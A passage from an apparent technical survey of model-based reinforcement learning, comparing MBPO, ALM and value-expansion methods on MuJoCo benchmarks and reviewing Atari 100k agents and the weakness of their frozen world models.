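- The returns that the model predicted for a policy closely matched its real returns, so the policy had not learned to exploit errors in the model.

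The first test addresses the objection raised against SimPLe on Atari, that more updates could replace the model. But it covers only one task, and it ran SAC without the later techniques that make frequent updates more effective.

### Similar robots in a second benchmark

The DeepMind Control Suite, used in the MAD-TD experiments, contains many of the same kinds of robots as Gym. Both collections use the MuJoCo physics simulator, and in both the agent receives measurements such as joint angles and speeds instead of images. They differ in several details:

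| | Gym | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | No common scale | Between 0 and 1 |
| After a fall | Episode ends in tasks such as Hopper | Episode continues to 1,000 steps |
| Controlled joints in Hopper | 3 | 4 |
| Physics calculation | Smaller time steps, more accurate method | Larger time steps, simpler method |

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained agents on both versions of Hopper, with 30 runs each. SAC solved the Gym version but performed poorly in the Control Suite. MBPO did at least as well as SAC in Gym but earned no reward in the Control Suite.

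MBPO may fail in the Control Suite because an agent that falls over early spends the rest of the episode collecting transitions with no reward. To test this, Voelcker and colleagues stopped Gym from ending episodes after a fall. MBPO then struggled in Gym too, but SAC did about as well as before, and so did ALM, another model-based method. ALM had also earned nothing in the Control Suite, so the way episodes end is only part of the explanation. The model-based planning agent TD-MPC2 performs well on the Control Suite's Hopper, so the task is not too hard for all model-based methods.

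Barkley and Fridovich-Keil extended the comparison to six Gym tasks and fifteen Control Suite tasks, with six runs per task. Few researchers had tested MBPO in the Control Suite before, and computing time may be one reason. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimated that the original program would need more than 100 days on one graphics processor to complete six runs of 500,000 steps on each of six tasks. Their faster version needed about four days.

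In a 2025 paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO with one-step rollouts and the same settings in both benchmarks. In Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six tasks, and it was as data-efficient as the original version with longer rollouts. In the Control Suite, it matched SAC on some tasks, learned more slowly on others, and never improved on a random policy on the rest. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil counted six such failures in the 2025 paper but seven in a 2026 follow-up. The seven were two Hopper tasks, three tasks with a humanoid and two with a four-legged robot.

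The 2025 paper concludes that simulated data reduced data efficiency on all fifteen tasks. This claim is stronger than the paper's description of the learning curves, which includes tasks where MBPO matched SAC. The paper is also inconsistent about how often SAC updates. The text gives one update per step, but the table of settings lists 20 for both methods. If SAC made only one update per step, MBPO's extra updates could explain some of its lead in Gym.

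### ALM fails on the same tasks

*Simplifying Model-based RL* (Ghugare, Bharadhwaj et al., 2022) introduced Aligned Latent Models (ALM), a method that uses its world model differently. An encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and the model predicts the next list. The encoder, model and policy all train to maximize the same objective, which is predicted reward minus a penalty for errors in the predicted lists. This discourages the policy from entering situations that the model predicts badly.

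ALM trains its policy on simulated rollouts, as MBPO does, but trains its critic only on real data. It also builds on DDPG instead of SAC. Ghugare and colleagues found that, in Gym, ALM matched or exceeded the data efficiency of earlier methods and reached SAC's performance in about half the computing time.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran ALM on the six Control Suite tasks where MBPO had failed, and ALM did not improve on a random policy either. They then trained ALM's policy on real transitions instead of simulated rollouts and left the other settings unchanged. This version performed well, so the failure came from training on simulated data.

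This does not apply to every Dyna-style method. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note that DreamerV3, which also trains its policy on simulated rollouts, is among the most data-efficient agents in the Control Suite.

### The search for a cause

MBPO's failures also depended on simulated data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied the simulated share of each batch on two tasks, hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, in which the robot only has to stay upright. Agents that used more simulated data had lower final returns.

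The most obvious possible explanation for MBPO's failures was an inaccurate model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's error by dividing the length of the error vector by the length of the vector containing the true next state and reward. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%. In all six Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25%. In the Control Suite tasks where MBPO failed, it stayed above 25%, and in the Hopper tasks it exceeded 100%, even on the model's training data.

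This measure can easily miss a bad reward prediction because the reward is only one number among many. If the state vector has a magnitude of 10 and the reward is 0.8, a model that predicts the state perfectly but predicts a reward of zero has an error of only 8%.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then varied the model's size, its learning rate, how often it trained, how much data it generated and other settings. They tried 174 combinations in 441 runs, and none worked consistently. On hopper-stand, the best run briefly reached a return of 93 and then collapsed, while SAC averaged 300 after the same 50,000 steps. Some settings reduced the model's error without improving the policy.

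The critics' estimates were also far off. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the true values lie between 0 and 100, excluding SAC's bonus for randomness. MBPO's estimates fell to around −100 million on some tasks, stayed near zero on others, and were too high on the four-legged robot. Layer normalisation prevented the most extreme estimates, but many critics' estimates then settled near zero.

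### Network resets

Another possible cause was loss of plasticity, where a neural network becomes less able to learn new things after long training. Frequent updates make this worse, and MBPO makes 20 per environment step. An agent can also overfit to its earliest experience, a problem called primacy bias.

A simple remedy is to periodically replace the networks' weights with new random ones while keeping the replay buffer, so that the new networks can learn from all the data collected so far. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), model-free agents with resets improved beyond their previous level on hopper-hop and humanoid-run. On cheetah-run, where primacy bias did not seem to be a problem, performance dipped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. Two standard remedies for overfitting, penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of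 the network, did not have the same benefit.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil first reset MBPO's world model every 20,000 steps, which made no difference. They then reset the policy, the critics and the temperature at the same interval. With these resets, MBPO beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin on the two four-legged robot tasks. It also began to learn humanoid-walk, although it remained behind SAC. On the other tasks it had failed, it still did no better than a random policy.

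However, SAC outperformed MBPO when both used the same resets. Loss of plasticity in the policy and critics explains some of MBPO's failures, but fixing it did not give MBPO an advantage over SAC.

### From wrong rewards to a failed policy

The 2025 paper concluded that the gap between the benchmarks was fundamental and that modern techniques could not fix it. The follow-up showed that two small changes to what the model predicts could fix most of the failures. The earlier search did not find these changes because it varied the model's size and training but not its prediction targets.

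Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2026) investigated the cause in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*. A failing agent collects poor data, which makes it hard to tell whether the model or the policy went wrong first. To avoid this problem, they trained SAC on humanoid-stand, saved its replay buffer, and trained MBPO's model on that data bit by bit, as if the agent were collecting it. Even with good data, the model predicted rewards close to zero in states where the real rewards were clearly positive.

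They traced this error to differences in scale. MBPO's model learns to predict the change in the state and the reward together. Suppose the state has 50 components, whose changes each have a standard deviation of 10, while the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3. A model that predicts only averages has a total squared error of about 5,000, of which the reward contributes 0.09. Learning to predict the reward would therefore barely reduce the error. MBPO's loss also divides each squared error by a variance that the network predicts, which could in principle even out such differences, but it did not in the experiments.

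The failure then develops as follows:

1. The model predicts rewards near zero, even when the real rewards are high.
2. Simulated transitions make up 95% of each batch, so they dominate the critics' targets. If the real reward is always 0.8 and the predicted reward is 0, the average is 0.04. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that learns this average gives a value of 4 instead of 80.
3. The critics can no longer tell the policy which actions are better, so it does not improve.
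4. The agent keeps collecting similar, poor experience, which gives the model few examples of high rewards to learn from.

Rewards near zero explain why many critics settled near zero, but they don't explain estimates of −100 million. Even a predicted reward of −1 at every step would lower the value only to −100. The most extreme estimates must have another cause, possibly runaway bootstrapping like that in the two-state example.

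The problem probably went unnoticed in Gym because rewards there do not have to lie between 0 and 1, so they can be closer in scale to the state changes.

This explanation does not easily apply to ALM, which has a separate network for rewards and trains its critic only on real data. The follow-up concentrates on MBPO, so the reason for ALM's failure is still unresolved.

### Two changes to the model's targets

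The first repair rescales every target, including the reward, to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the example with 50 state changes, the reward then accounts for 1/51 of the initial error instead of about 1/55,000. On humanoid-stand, this nearly eliminated the error in predicted rewards. The critics' estimates rose as the agent explored. MBPO outperformed a random policy for the first time, but it still did worse than SAC.

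The second repair makes the model predict the next state instead of the change from the current state. Predicting changes is common because most parts of a state change little in a single step, so the model only has to learn the difference. But on humanoid-stand, the networks' estimated uncertainty was much higher than on Gym's two-legged walker. Predicting the next state greatly reduced this uncertainty.

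Part of that reduction may reflect only a change of units. Suppose a joint angle has a standard deviation of 1, its change per step has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model's uncertainty is 0.05. After rescaling, the variance is 0.25 if the model predicts the change but only 0.0025 if it predicts the angle. The agents' returns are therefore better evidence that the second repair helps.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested every combination of the two repairs on the seven failed tasks, with three runs each:

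| Model predicts | Original scales | Rescaled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state | Near random | Modest improvement |
| Next state | Near random | Strong results on five of seven tasks |

In the main comparison, with six runs per task, MBPO with both repairs beat SAC on all three humanoid tasks and both four-legged robot tasks. It also kept its strong performance on the six Gym tasks.

A larger model improved the results further, but the paper is inconsistent about which tasks benefited. The main text reports larger gains on the four-legged robot, while the appendix says that only the humanoid tasks benefited.

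The five wins are over SAC without resets. In the 2025 paper, MBPO with resets also beat ordinary SAC on the four-legged robot but lost to SAC with resets. Comparing the repaired MBPO to SAC with resets would be a stricter test of whether the model saves data.

### Why filtering out uncertain predictions did not help

Another way to deal with a bad model is to discard its most uncertain predictions. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried two existing methods of this kind on humanoid-stand. M2AC kept the half of the simulated transitions on which the networks agreed most, and slightly reduced their rewards based on how much the networks still disagreed. MACURA kept a transition only if the disagreement was below a threshold, so it could reject all of them.

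Neither method learned the task with the original model, but both did after the two repairs to the model. Disagreement between networks reveals errors that differ between them. If all seven networks predict a reward near zero, they agree, and the filter has no basis for rejecting the prediction. M2AC's penalty can only lower the predicted reward further.

However, the experiment used a lenient threshold for MACURA. The threshold was five times the average, across rounds of simulated data, of the 95th percentile of disagreement, so MACURA would have accepted nearly all transitions unless disagreement rose sharply during training. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil chose this setting because MACURA's developers had used it for the Gym humanoid, and did not tune either method extensively.

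### The remaining failures on Hopper

The repairs did not solve hopper-stand or hopper-hop. The rewards no longer collapsed and the model's uncertainty fell, but the agents still learned little.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspected the robot's contact sensor, which measures the force on its foot. The signal jumps when the foot touches the ground, but MBPO's model describes each number with a bell curve, which has a single peak. Suppose the model's inputs leave it equally likely that the foot will still be in the air, with a force of 0, or will have landed, with a force of 2. The model's best single estimate is then 1, which never occurs. Most samples from the curve also fall between or outside the two real values, so sampling does not solve the problem.

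This explanation was tested by removing the contact signal from both agents' observations. The repaired MBPO then matched SAC on hopper-stand but still fell short on hopper-hop. The contact signal can therefore explain the failure on hopper-stand, but not all of the failure on hopper-hop. Better predictions alone may not be enough on Hopper, since MBPO did worse than SAC there even with a perfect model.

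## What a perfect simulator adds

The last Hopper result comes from an experiment that gives the agent a perfect model, the environment's own simulator. Wherever the algorithm would use a learned model's prediction, the program sets the simulator to the same state, applies the action and records what happens. These extra transitions do not count as environment steps. The experiment separates prediction errors from other limits on data efficiency. If an agent learns much faster with the perfect model than with a learned one, more accurate models would save data; otherwise, something else is limiting the agent. The setup has no practical use, because an agent with free access to the simulator could train there directly.

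### Value expansion

Value expansion means improving value estimates with H-step rollouts of the current policy, without adding simulated transitions to the training data. With SAC as the base agent, the estimate is

Qᴴ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ γᵗ [ r_t − α log π(a_t | s_t) ] + γᴴ V(s_H)

The sum runs from t = 1 to H − 1, and V(s_H) is the critic's value for the final state, including SAC's bonus for randomness. For H = 0, Qᴴ is just the critic's own estimate. An agent can use the formula in two ways:

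- Critic expansion puts it into the critic's training target, r + γ [ Qᴴ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]. The reward r and next state s′ come from the replay buffer, and the rollout starts from s′.
- Actor expansion uses it to train the policy, also called the actor. The agent adjusts the policy to raise the average of Qᴴ(s, a) − α log π(a | s) over stored states.

How much this helps depends on how good the critic already is. Suppose every step brings a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, so the true value is 20. Ignoring the bonus for randomness, critic expansion gives these targets:

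| Critic's estimate | H = 0 | H = 5 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 15.9 |
| 19 | 19.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |

An untrained critic gains a lot from a long rollout, while a critic that is nearly right gains almost nothing.

### Five control tasks

*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of expansion on five simulated tasks. Two involve a pendulum or a pole on a cart, and three involve the walking or running robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The experiments used rollouts of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps, with nine runs per setting. The learned model was an ensemble of five networks based on MBPO's.

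Longer rollouts usually helped up to about five steps, but each additional step helped less than the one before. Beyond that, performance stopped improving and sometimes fell. This also happened with the perfect model, so growing prediction errors cannot be the main reason. At the same rollout length, the learned model did only slightly worse than the perfect one on most tasks.

Palenicek and colleagues also compared these agents with Retrace, a model-free form of value expansion that follows stored trajectories instead of simulated ones. The difficulty is that older policies chose the stored actions. Retrace starts from the critic's current estimate and adds a series of corrections:

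target = Q(s₀, a₀) + Σ γᵗ c_t [ r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t) ]

The sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. Each bracket is the difference between the critic's estimate and the one computed from the next stored step. The weight c_t starts at 1. At each later step, Retrace multiplies it by the stored action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, with this ratio capped at 1. If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to take each stored action, the weight after five steps is about 0.03. Retrace therefore uses an old trajectory only as far as the current policy might plausibly have followed it. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the target is the ordinary H-step estimate.

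In the 2023 experiments, the model-based agents were only marginally more data-efficient than Retrace, and they took far longer to train. These are the times for Hopper and Walker2d on one graphics processor, where SAC without any expansion took 20 minutes:

| | H = 1 | H = 5 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrace | 20 min | 23 min | 40 min |
| Critic expansion, perfect model | 1 h 20 min | 5 h 30 min | 30 h 20 min |
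| Actor expansion, perfect model | 9 h 40 min | 55 h | 278 h |

### What changed in the 2024 extension

The first paper mostly compared learning curves side by side. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) combined the results across tasks, scoring each run relative to SAC's best performance on that task and averaging the middle half of the runs. With critic expansion, the perfect model reached a final performance up to about 20% higher than SAC or the learned model, a difference that was hard to see in the separate curves. It also reached SAC's best level sooner. The advantage of a perfect model is larger than the first paper suggested, although Palenicek and colleagues still considered it underwhelming for the computation involved.

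By contrast, critic expansion with the learned model now had almost the same data efficiency as Retrace, and was slightly worse with long rollouts. Actor expansion did not reach a higher final performance with the perfect model than with the learned one, and it learned slightly faster with the learned model.

The extension also tested Breakout, Freeway, Asterix and Space Invaders from MinAtar, a collection of small versions of Atari games. The base agent was DQN, which has no separate policy to train, so only critic expansion applied. With rollouts of up to ten steps, neither the perfect model nor Retrace improved on plain DQN, and long rollouts sometimes reduced performance.

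### Why longer rollouts stopped helping the critic

Longer rollouts make the targets noisier, because SAC's policy picks its actions partly at random. Palenicek and colleagues tested whether this noise explains why the gains end. They repeated the experiments with DDPG, where longer rollouts add no noise because both the policy and the simulators are deterministic. They also ran SAC with each critic target averaged over 30 rollouts. The gains ended as before in both cases. The critic's gradients also looked normal at every rollout length, and changing the discount factor made no difference on the pendulum, the only task where they tried it.

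The targets themselves provide a more promising clue. At 25 points during a SAC training run, Palenicek and colleagues calculated targets with different rollout lengths for 10,000 stored states and actions. The average target barely changed with rollout length, which suggests that the critic was already close to correct and left the model little to improve, as in the second row of the table of targets. However, they averaged over all the states, so overestimates in some could have hidden underestimates in others. The average also doesn't show whether the critic ranked actions correctly within each state, which the policy needs.

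The experiments also provide little evidence about the start of training, when the critic is worst and a model should help most. On the three robots, the agents collected 65,536 transitions before they started to learn, about two thirds of the Atari 100k budget. Because the dynamics were deterministic, one stored trajectory showed exactly what its actions would lead to. In a random environment, a model could average over many possible outcomes, which would give it a further advantage over Retrace.

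### Why long actor expansions fail

Actor expansion has a more specific problem. The critic is trained towards a fixed number, so how the rollout produced that number does not matter. Training the actor requires calculating how a small change in the policy would change the result, which means working backwards through every step of the rollout. In that calculation, the effect of the first action on the last state is a product of one factor per step.

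These factors are closely related to the constant L from the earlier bound on prediction errors, which measures how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. A perfect model has no prediction errors, but the true dynamics still magnify small changes. Over 30 steps, a change grows by a factor of 237 if each step multiplies it by 1.2, and by a factor of about a billion if each step doubles it. Gradients this large give the right direction only for tiny changes to the policy, so an ordinary update overshoots.

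On HalfCheetah, the spread of the actor's gradients exploded from three steps onwards with the true dynamics, but only from 20 steps with the learned model. A possible reason is that a neural network smooths out the sudden forces when a foot hits the ground, which would make its predictions less accurate but its gradients easier to use. The spread also exploded on Hopper with long rollouts in the learned model. Exploding gradients ended some runs early, and on most tasks the agents found no good policy with the longer rollouts.

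Zidan and colleagues describe methods that use gradients through a model as highly sensitive to the model's accuracy. Poor models can cause problems for these methods, but the HalfCheetah result shows that a more accurate model can also make the gradients worse. Short actor expansions are much safer, and in Palenicek and colleagues' tests they did about as well as short critic expansions. Earlier, *On the model-based stochastic value gradient for continuous reinforcement learning* (2020) trained a policy with gradients through a learned model and kept the critic model-free. This agent outperformed the best model-free agents of the time in both data efficiency and final reward, and did well on a difficult humanoid task.

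### A perfect model inside MBPO

Palenicek and colleagues left out Dyna-style methods because they considered it trivial to say what a perfect simulator would add. If simulated transitions are as good as real ones, an agent can generate as many as it likes without collecting more real data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran the experiment in their 2025 paper and found that the answer was less obvious.

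To give MBPO the true reward and next state for each simulated action, researchers modified the Control Suite's simulator so that it could start from any state. Everything else stayed the same, including the one-step rollouts and the 95% share of simulated data. The test covered six tasks, with six runs each. They included tasks where MBPO had done reasonably well with a learned model and tasks where it had never improved on a random policy.

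With the perfect model, MBPO began to learn on tasks where it had failed completely. The critics' extreme underestimates also essentially vanished, which confirms that wrong predictions had caused them. But on at least three of the six tasks, MBPO still did not consistently learn faster than SAC, and on Hopper it fell short of SAC. (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's summary that MBPO with a perfect model "still fails to match or outperform SAC" is stronger than these results.)

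The two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

| | Palenicek and colleagues | Barkley and Fridovich-Keil |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Value targets or policy gradients | Training data |
| Rollout length | 1 to 30 steps | 1 step |
| Perfect model against learned model | Small gain for the critic, none for the actor | Large gain where the learned model had failed |
| Perfect model against SAC | Up to about 20% better with critic expansion | No consistent advantage |

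Differences in the quality of the learned models can explain the apparent contradiction in the third row. Palenicek and colleagues' model worked well on their tasks, while MBPO's model predicted rewards near zero on at least one of the tasks where MBPO failed. A perfect model can make a failing agent succeed if it replaces one that misses the reward, but it changes much less if the learned model was already decent. Palenicek and colleagues also note that poor models can still do harm. They mention only changes in state when describing their learned model, so their agents may have used the true reward function, which would have avoided MBPO's main problem.

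### Why true transitions may not be enough

Palenicek and colleagues are right that a Dyna-style agent could benefit without limit from a perfect model. It could learn a task with hardly any environment steps by running whole episodes in the simulator. MBPO uses the model in a much more restricted way. Over 10,000 environment steps it generates 4 million simulated transitions, but none goes more than one action beyond a state the agent has already visited. If a humanoid robot has never stood up, the agent therefore gets a large amount of simulated data about lying on the floor.

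The agent therefore still has to explore in the real environment. This explains why a perfect model may add little, but not why MBPO would do worse than SAC, which also has to explore. The mix of actions in the training data might explain the difference. SAC trains on actions from many past policies, while most of MBPO's training data uses the current policy's actions. If that policy has settled on poor actions, the critic trains on few examples of better ones. Nobody has tested this explanation with a perfect model.

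Start states could also cause problems. In the two-state example, a mismatch between start states and next states made values diverge even under the true dynamics. Here, however, the perfect model removed the extreme underestimates, which suggests that such divergence was not the main problem. A milder mismatch could still slow learning without producing such obvious errors.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspected that MBPO's high replay ratio was why it did worse than SAC. Whether it could be the reason is unclear, because their paper is inconsistent about how often SAC updated. If both agents made 20 updates per step, the replay ratio alone cannot account for the difference. Network resets had helped MBPO on some tasks, but the paper reports no experiment that combines them with the perfect model.

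Neither paper tested long perfect rollouts as training data, which should favour a model most because there are no prediction errors to compound. Palenicek and colleagues used long rollouts only to calculate values and gradients, while Barkley and Fridovich-Keil kept MBPO's one-step setting. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's result therefore shows that accurate one-step predictions are not enough for MBPO to beat SAC reliably, but it does not establish the best a Dyna-style agent could do with an accurate model.

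### How could a repaired model do better than a perfect one?

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's 2026 repaired version of MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks with a learned model. This seems odd, because a perfect model could not do so consistently a year earlier. The later experiments used the same program, with one-step rollouts, the same share of simulated data and the same settings for SAC, so different settings don't explain the result, as far as the papers show.

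The tasks are harder to match, because the seven later tasks were all ones where the original MBPO had failed, while the six in the perfect-model test also included some where it had shown promise. The results agree on Hopper, where neither the perfect model nor the repaired one made MBPO better than SAC. The five wins were all on humanoid and four-legged robot tasks. If MBPO with the perfect model also beat SAC on the tasks of this kind in its test, the results don't contradict each other. This can't be checked from the 2025 paper's text, which doesn't list all six tasks or give a result for each.

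The repaired model may also have been more useful than the simulator on some tasks. In Young and colleagues' PanFlute environment, some learned models had this advantage because their errors were helpful. Random variation in a learned model's predictions might also keep the critic from overfitting to a small set of states. But there is no direct evidence of either effect in MBPO. The 2026 paper does not include a perfect-model run, and testing whether the repaired model was more useful would require training SAC, the repaired MBPO and MBPO with the simulator on the same seven tasks.

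## Atari since 2021: strong agents with weak world models

None of the agents in the 2019 dispute over SimPLe had a median score above 0.2 on Atari 100k, where 1 is human level. The best model-based and model-free agents now play at about human level or better after the same two hours of experience. Model-based agents have a small lead, but their world models are often surprisingly poor. A new policy that trains only inside the finished model usually does much worse than the original agent.

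### EfficientZero: search in a latent model

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human reference scores on average with so little data. It builds on the planning agent MuZero. One network compresses the last few frames into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. Another predicts the reward and the next latent state for any action. Before each move, the agent searches through possible futures:

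1. It starts at the current latent state and follows a sequence of actions through the model. It prefers actions with high estimated values, actions that its policy network rates as likely, and actions that it has rarely tried in this search.
2. When it reaches a new state, the value network estimates the future reward from there. The agent uses this estimate to update the values of the actions that led there.
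3. After 50 repetitions, it chooses a move based on how often the search tried each action. The policy network also learns to imitate these frequencies.

With 100,000 steps, MuZero itself reached a median score of only 0.23. Ye and colleagues made three changes:

- **Matching latent states.** MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and policies, which provide little information. EfficientZero also trains each predicted latent state to match the one computed from the real next frame. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.
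- **Predicting summed rewards.** In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to predict in which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over several steps.
- **Correcting old data.** Value targets normally add up several stored rewards, which an older policy may have earned. For older data, EfficientZero uses fewer stored rewards and then estimates the rest with a new search under the current policy.

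Removing each change in turn gave these results:

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Without matching latent states | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Without summed rewards | 1.48 | 0.55 |
| Without correction for old data | 1.48 | 0.84 |

Young and colleagues doubted that a model trained only on reward-related targets gets the full benefit of model learning, and the large drop in the second row is consistent with that doubt. Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn predicted latent states back into images. The decoder recovered the basic picture only when the model had learned to match latent states.

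*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) changed the search to need fewer simulations and also changed the value targets. Later in training, the target for an old transition is the average of the value estimates from a new search, with no stored rewards. The reported mean rose to 2.43 and the median to 1.29.

### BBF: a large network without planning

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced BBF, a model-free descendant of DQN. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* ranks BBF's main ingredients by importance, starting with a larger network and more updates per environment step. BBF performs best with eight updates per step. Periodically resetting part of the network helps it keep learning despite so many updates.

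BBF also changes its value targets during training. The number of stored rewards in each target gradually falls from ten to three, so the targets depend less on what older policies did. Meanwhile, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which increases the weight of a reward 100 steps away from 5% to 74%.

A less important ingredient of BBF is self-prediction, in which the network learns to predict its own representation of future frames. BBF does this only to learn better features. EfficientZero matches latent states in a very similar way, but also plans with its predictions.

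BBF and EfficientZero are hard to rank. BBF has the higher mean score (2.25 against 1.95), but EfficientZero has the higher median (1.09 against 0.92). *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) also compares their interquartile means (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores, which are 1.045 for BBF and 1.020 for EfficientZero. That difference is too small to settle which is better, because EfficientZero's scores come from only three runs per game, compared with 50 for BBF.

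A larger network does not always improve BBF. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) made BBF's network five times as wide, increasing it from 39 million to about 210 million parameters. With two updates per step, the IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72. They then trained five BBF networks of the original size and used the average of their value estimates in the targets. This agent, MeanQ-BBF, has 195 million parameters and reached an IQM of 0.96.

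Averaging reduces both noise and overestimation. In the earlier example of two equally good actions, Q-learning overestimated their value by 0.5 on average. Averaging five networks with independent errors of the same size reduces the overestimate to about 0.25. MeanQ-BBF takes about eight times as much computing time as BBF, and the single wide network takes 14 times as much.

### Agents that practise inside the model

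Most other model-based agents on Atari use a Dyna-style loop, as SimPLe did, but predict the game in different ways:

- **DreamerV3** predicts latent states with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames. The policy trains on rollouts of these states, so the agent doesn't have to generate images during practice.
- **STORM** and **TWISTER** also use latent states, but predict them with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. TWISTER adds an objective that trains the model to distinguish the correct future state from others.
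- **DIAMOND** predicts images with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in several steps. Its policy trains on the generated images.
- **Simulus** divides each image into a grid of discrete tokens and predicts the tokens of the next frame, much as a language model predicts words.

Token models can make objects appear twice or vanish. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a step that compares the predicted tokens with those of the previous frame. Each token in the new frame is either a copy of an old one or newly generated, and the model can copy each old token only once. This method, called ITC, raised Simulus's IQM from 0.99 to 1.09 without changing its network.

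### Scores, size and computing time

The table groups the agents by how they use predictions. For agents that practise inside a world model, the size includes only that model. Training times are for one game on one RTX 3090 graphics card, as measured in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent | Year | IQM | Parameters | Training time |
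|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search in a model** | | | | |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.02 | | |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | about 1.26 | | |
| **Practice inside a model** | | | | |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 0.49 | 223 million | 4–4.5 hours |
| STORM | 2023 | 0.56 | 12 million | 5–5.5 hours |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 0.64 | 10 million | 145–150 hours |
| Simulus | 2025 | 0.99 | 17 million | 23–25 hours |
| ITC | 2026 | 1.09 | 17 million | |
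| **Model-free** | | | | |
| Rainbow, van Hasselt and colleagues | 2019 | 0.18 | | |
| BBF, 8 updates per step | 2023 | 1.05 | 39 million | |
| BBF, 2 updates per step | 2026 test | 0.84 | 39 million | |
| MeanQ-BBF, 2 updates per step | 2026 | 0.96 | 195 million | |

The figure for EfficientZero V2 is the average of the middle half of its published game scores. The same calculation gives 1.08 for BBF and 1.04 for EfficientZero, close to their published values. But the game scores for EfficientZero V2 give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, which do not match the averages stated in the paper.

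On these figures, EfficientZero V2 is the strongest agent that searches, and ITC is the strongest that practises inside a model. BBF with eight updates per step has the highest model-free score. MeanQ-BBF might do better with eight updates, as Feigenbaum and colleagues expect, but they did not have the computing power to test it. The scores of the original EfficientZero, DreamerV3, STORM and DIAMOND are now mainly of historical interest. (*NASDAQ (2026)* gives DreamerV3 a mean of 1.25, against 0.91 for the newer model-free agent MR.Q.)

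ITC's lead over BBF is small, and its score comes from only five runs per game. EfficientZero V2 has a clearer lead and beats BBF in 16 of the 26 games. It also uses fewer parameters and updates, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its model and search. But it scores zero in Freeway, where BBF averages 25.5 points. Many papers on world models report only means or medians without confidence intervals, which Zidan and colleagues say makes published comparisons hard to interpret.

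### Training a new policy in a frozen model

If a world model is a good copy of a game, an agent should be able to learn the game inside it. Lu and colleagues tested this in Pong. They reproduced five agents, each with one training seed, and froze their final world models. They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each model, using the agent's own training method but no real experience. The policies then played 20 episodes of the real game, where returns range from −21 to 21.

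| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Random play scores −20.7, so the new policies from DreamerV3 and STORM learned nothing useful.

Lu and colleagues also let a separate policy, trained in the real game, play inside each model. The agents' original policies had produced consistent-looking games there, but with the new policy the ball or a paddle sometimes disappeared, the ball changed direction for no reason, and STORM's model did not respond properly to actions. A model can therefore look accurate while its own agent is playing and still fail when another policy acts differently.

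The test covered all 26 games for four of the agents. DIAMOND would have needed about 17 days per game.

| Agent | New policy worse | Equal | New policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| TWISTER | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| Simulus | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| STORM | 26 | 0 | 0 |

With one seed per agent, results for individual games are unreliable. The reproduced TWISTER, for example, scored 0 in Freeway, where its developers had reported 32. But the new policy did worse in 93 of 104 comparisons, so chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

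The size of the drop differs greatly between agents. With Simulus, the new policy kept at least 60% of the original agent's lead over random play in 18 games, although its score in Kangaroo fell from 8,220 to 0. With STORM, the new policy scored zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns more than 10,000 points. Simulus's world model is therefore much more useful on its own than STORM's, even though both new policies score below the original agents in most games.

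### Does fresh experience keep the model useful?

Lu and colleagues suggest that these world models work as local data augmenters, producing useful variations on what the agent is currently doing without having to simulate the whole game. If the policy learns to exploit an error in the model, it will soon try the same behaviour in the real game, and the resulting data can then correct the model. A frozen model is never updated with this data, so the error remains.

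To test the idea, Lu and colleagues trained the agents on Pong for 1.5 times the usual length and stopped updating the world model at different points, while the agents kept playing the real game and training their policies. If continued updates are essential, stopping them should lower the final return, and stopping them earlier should lower it more.

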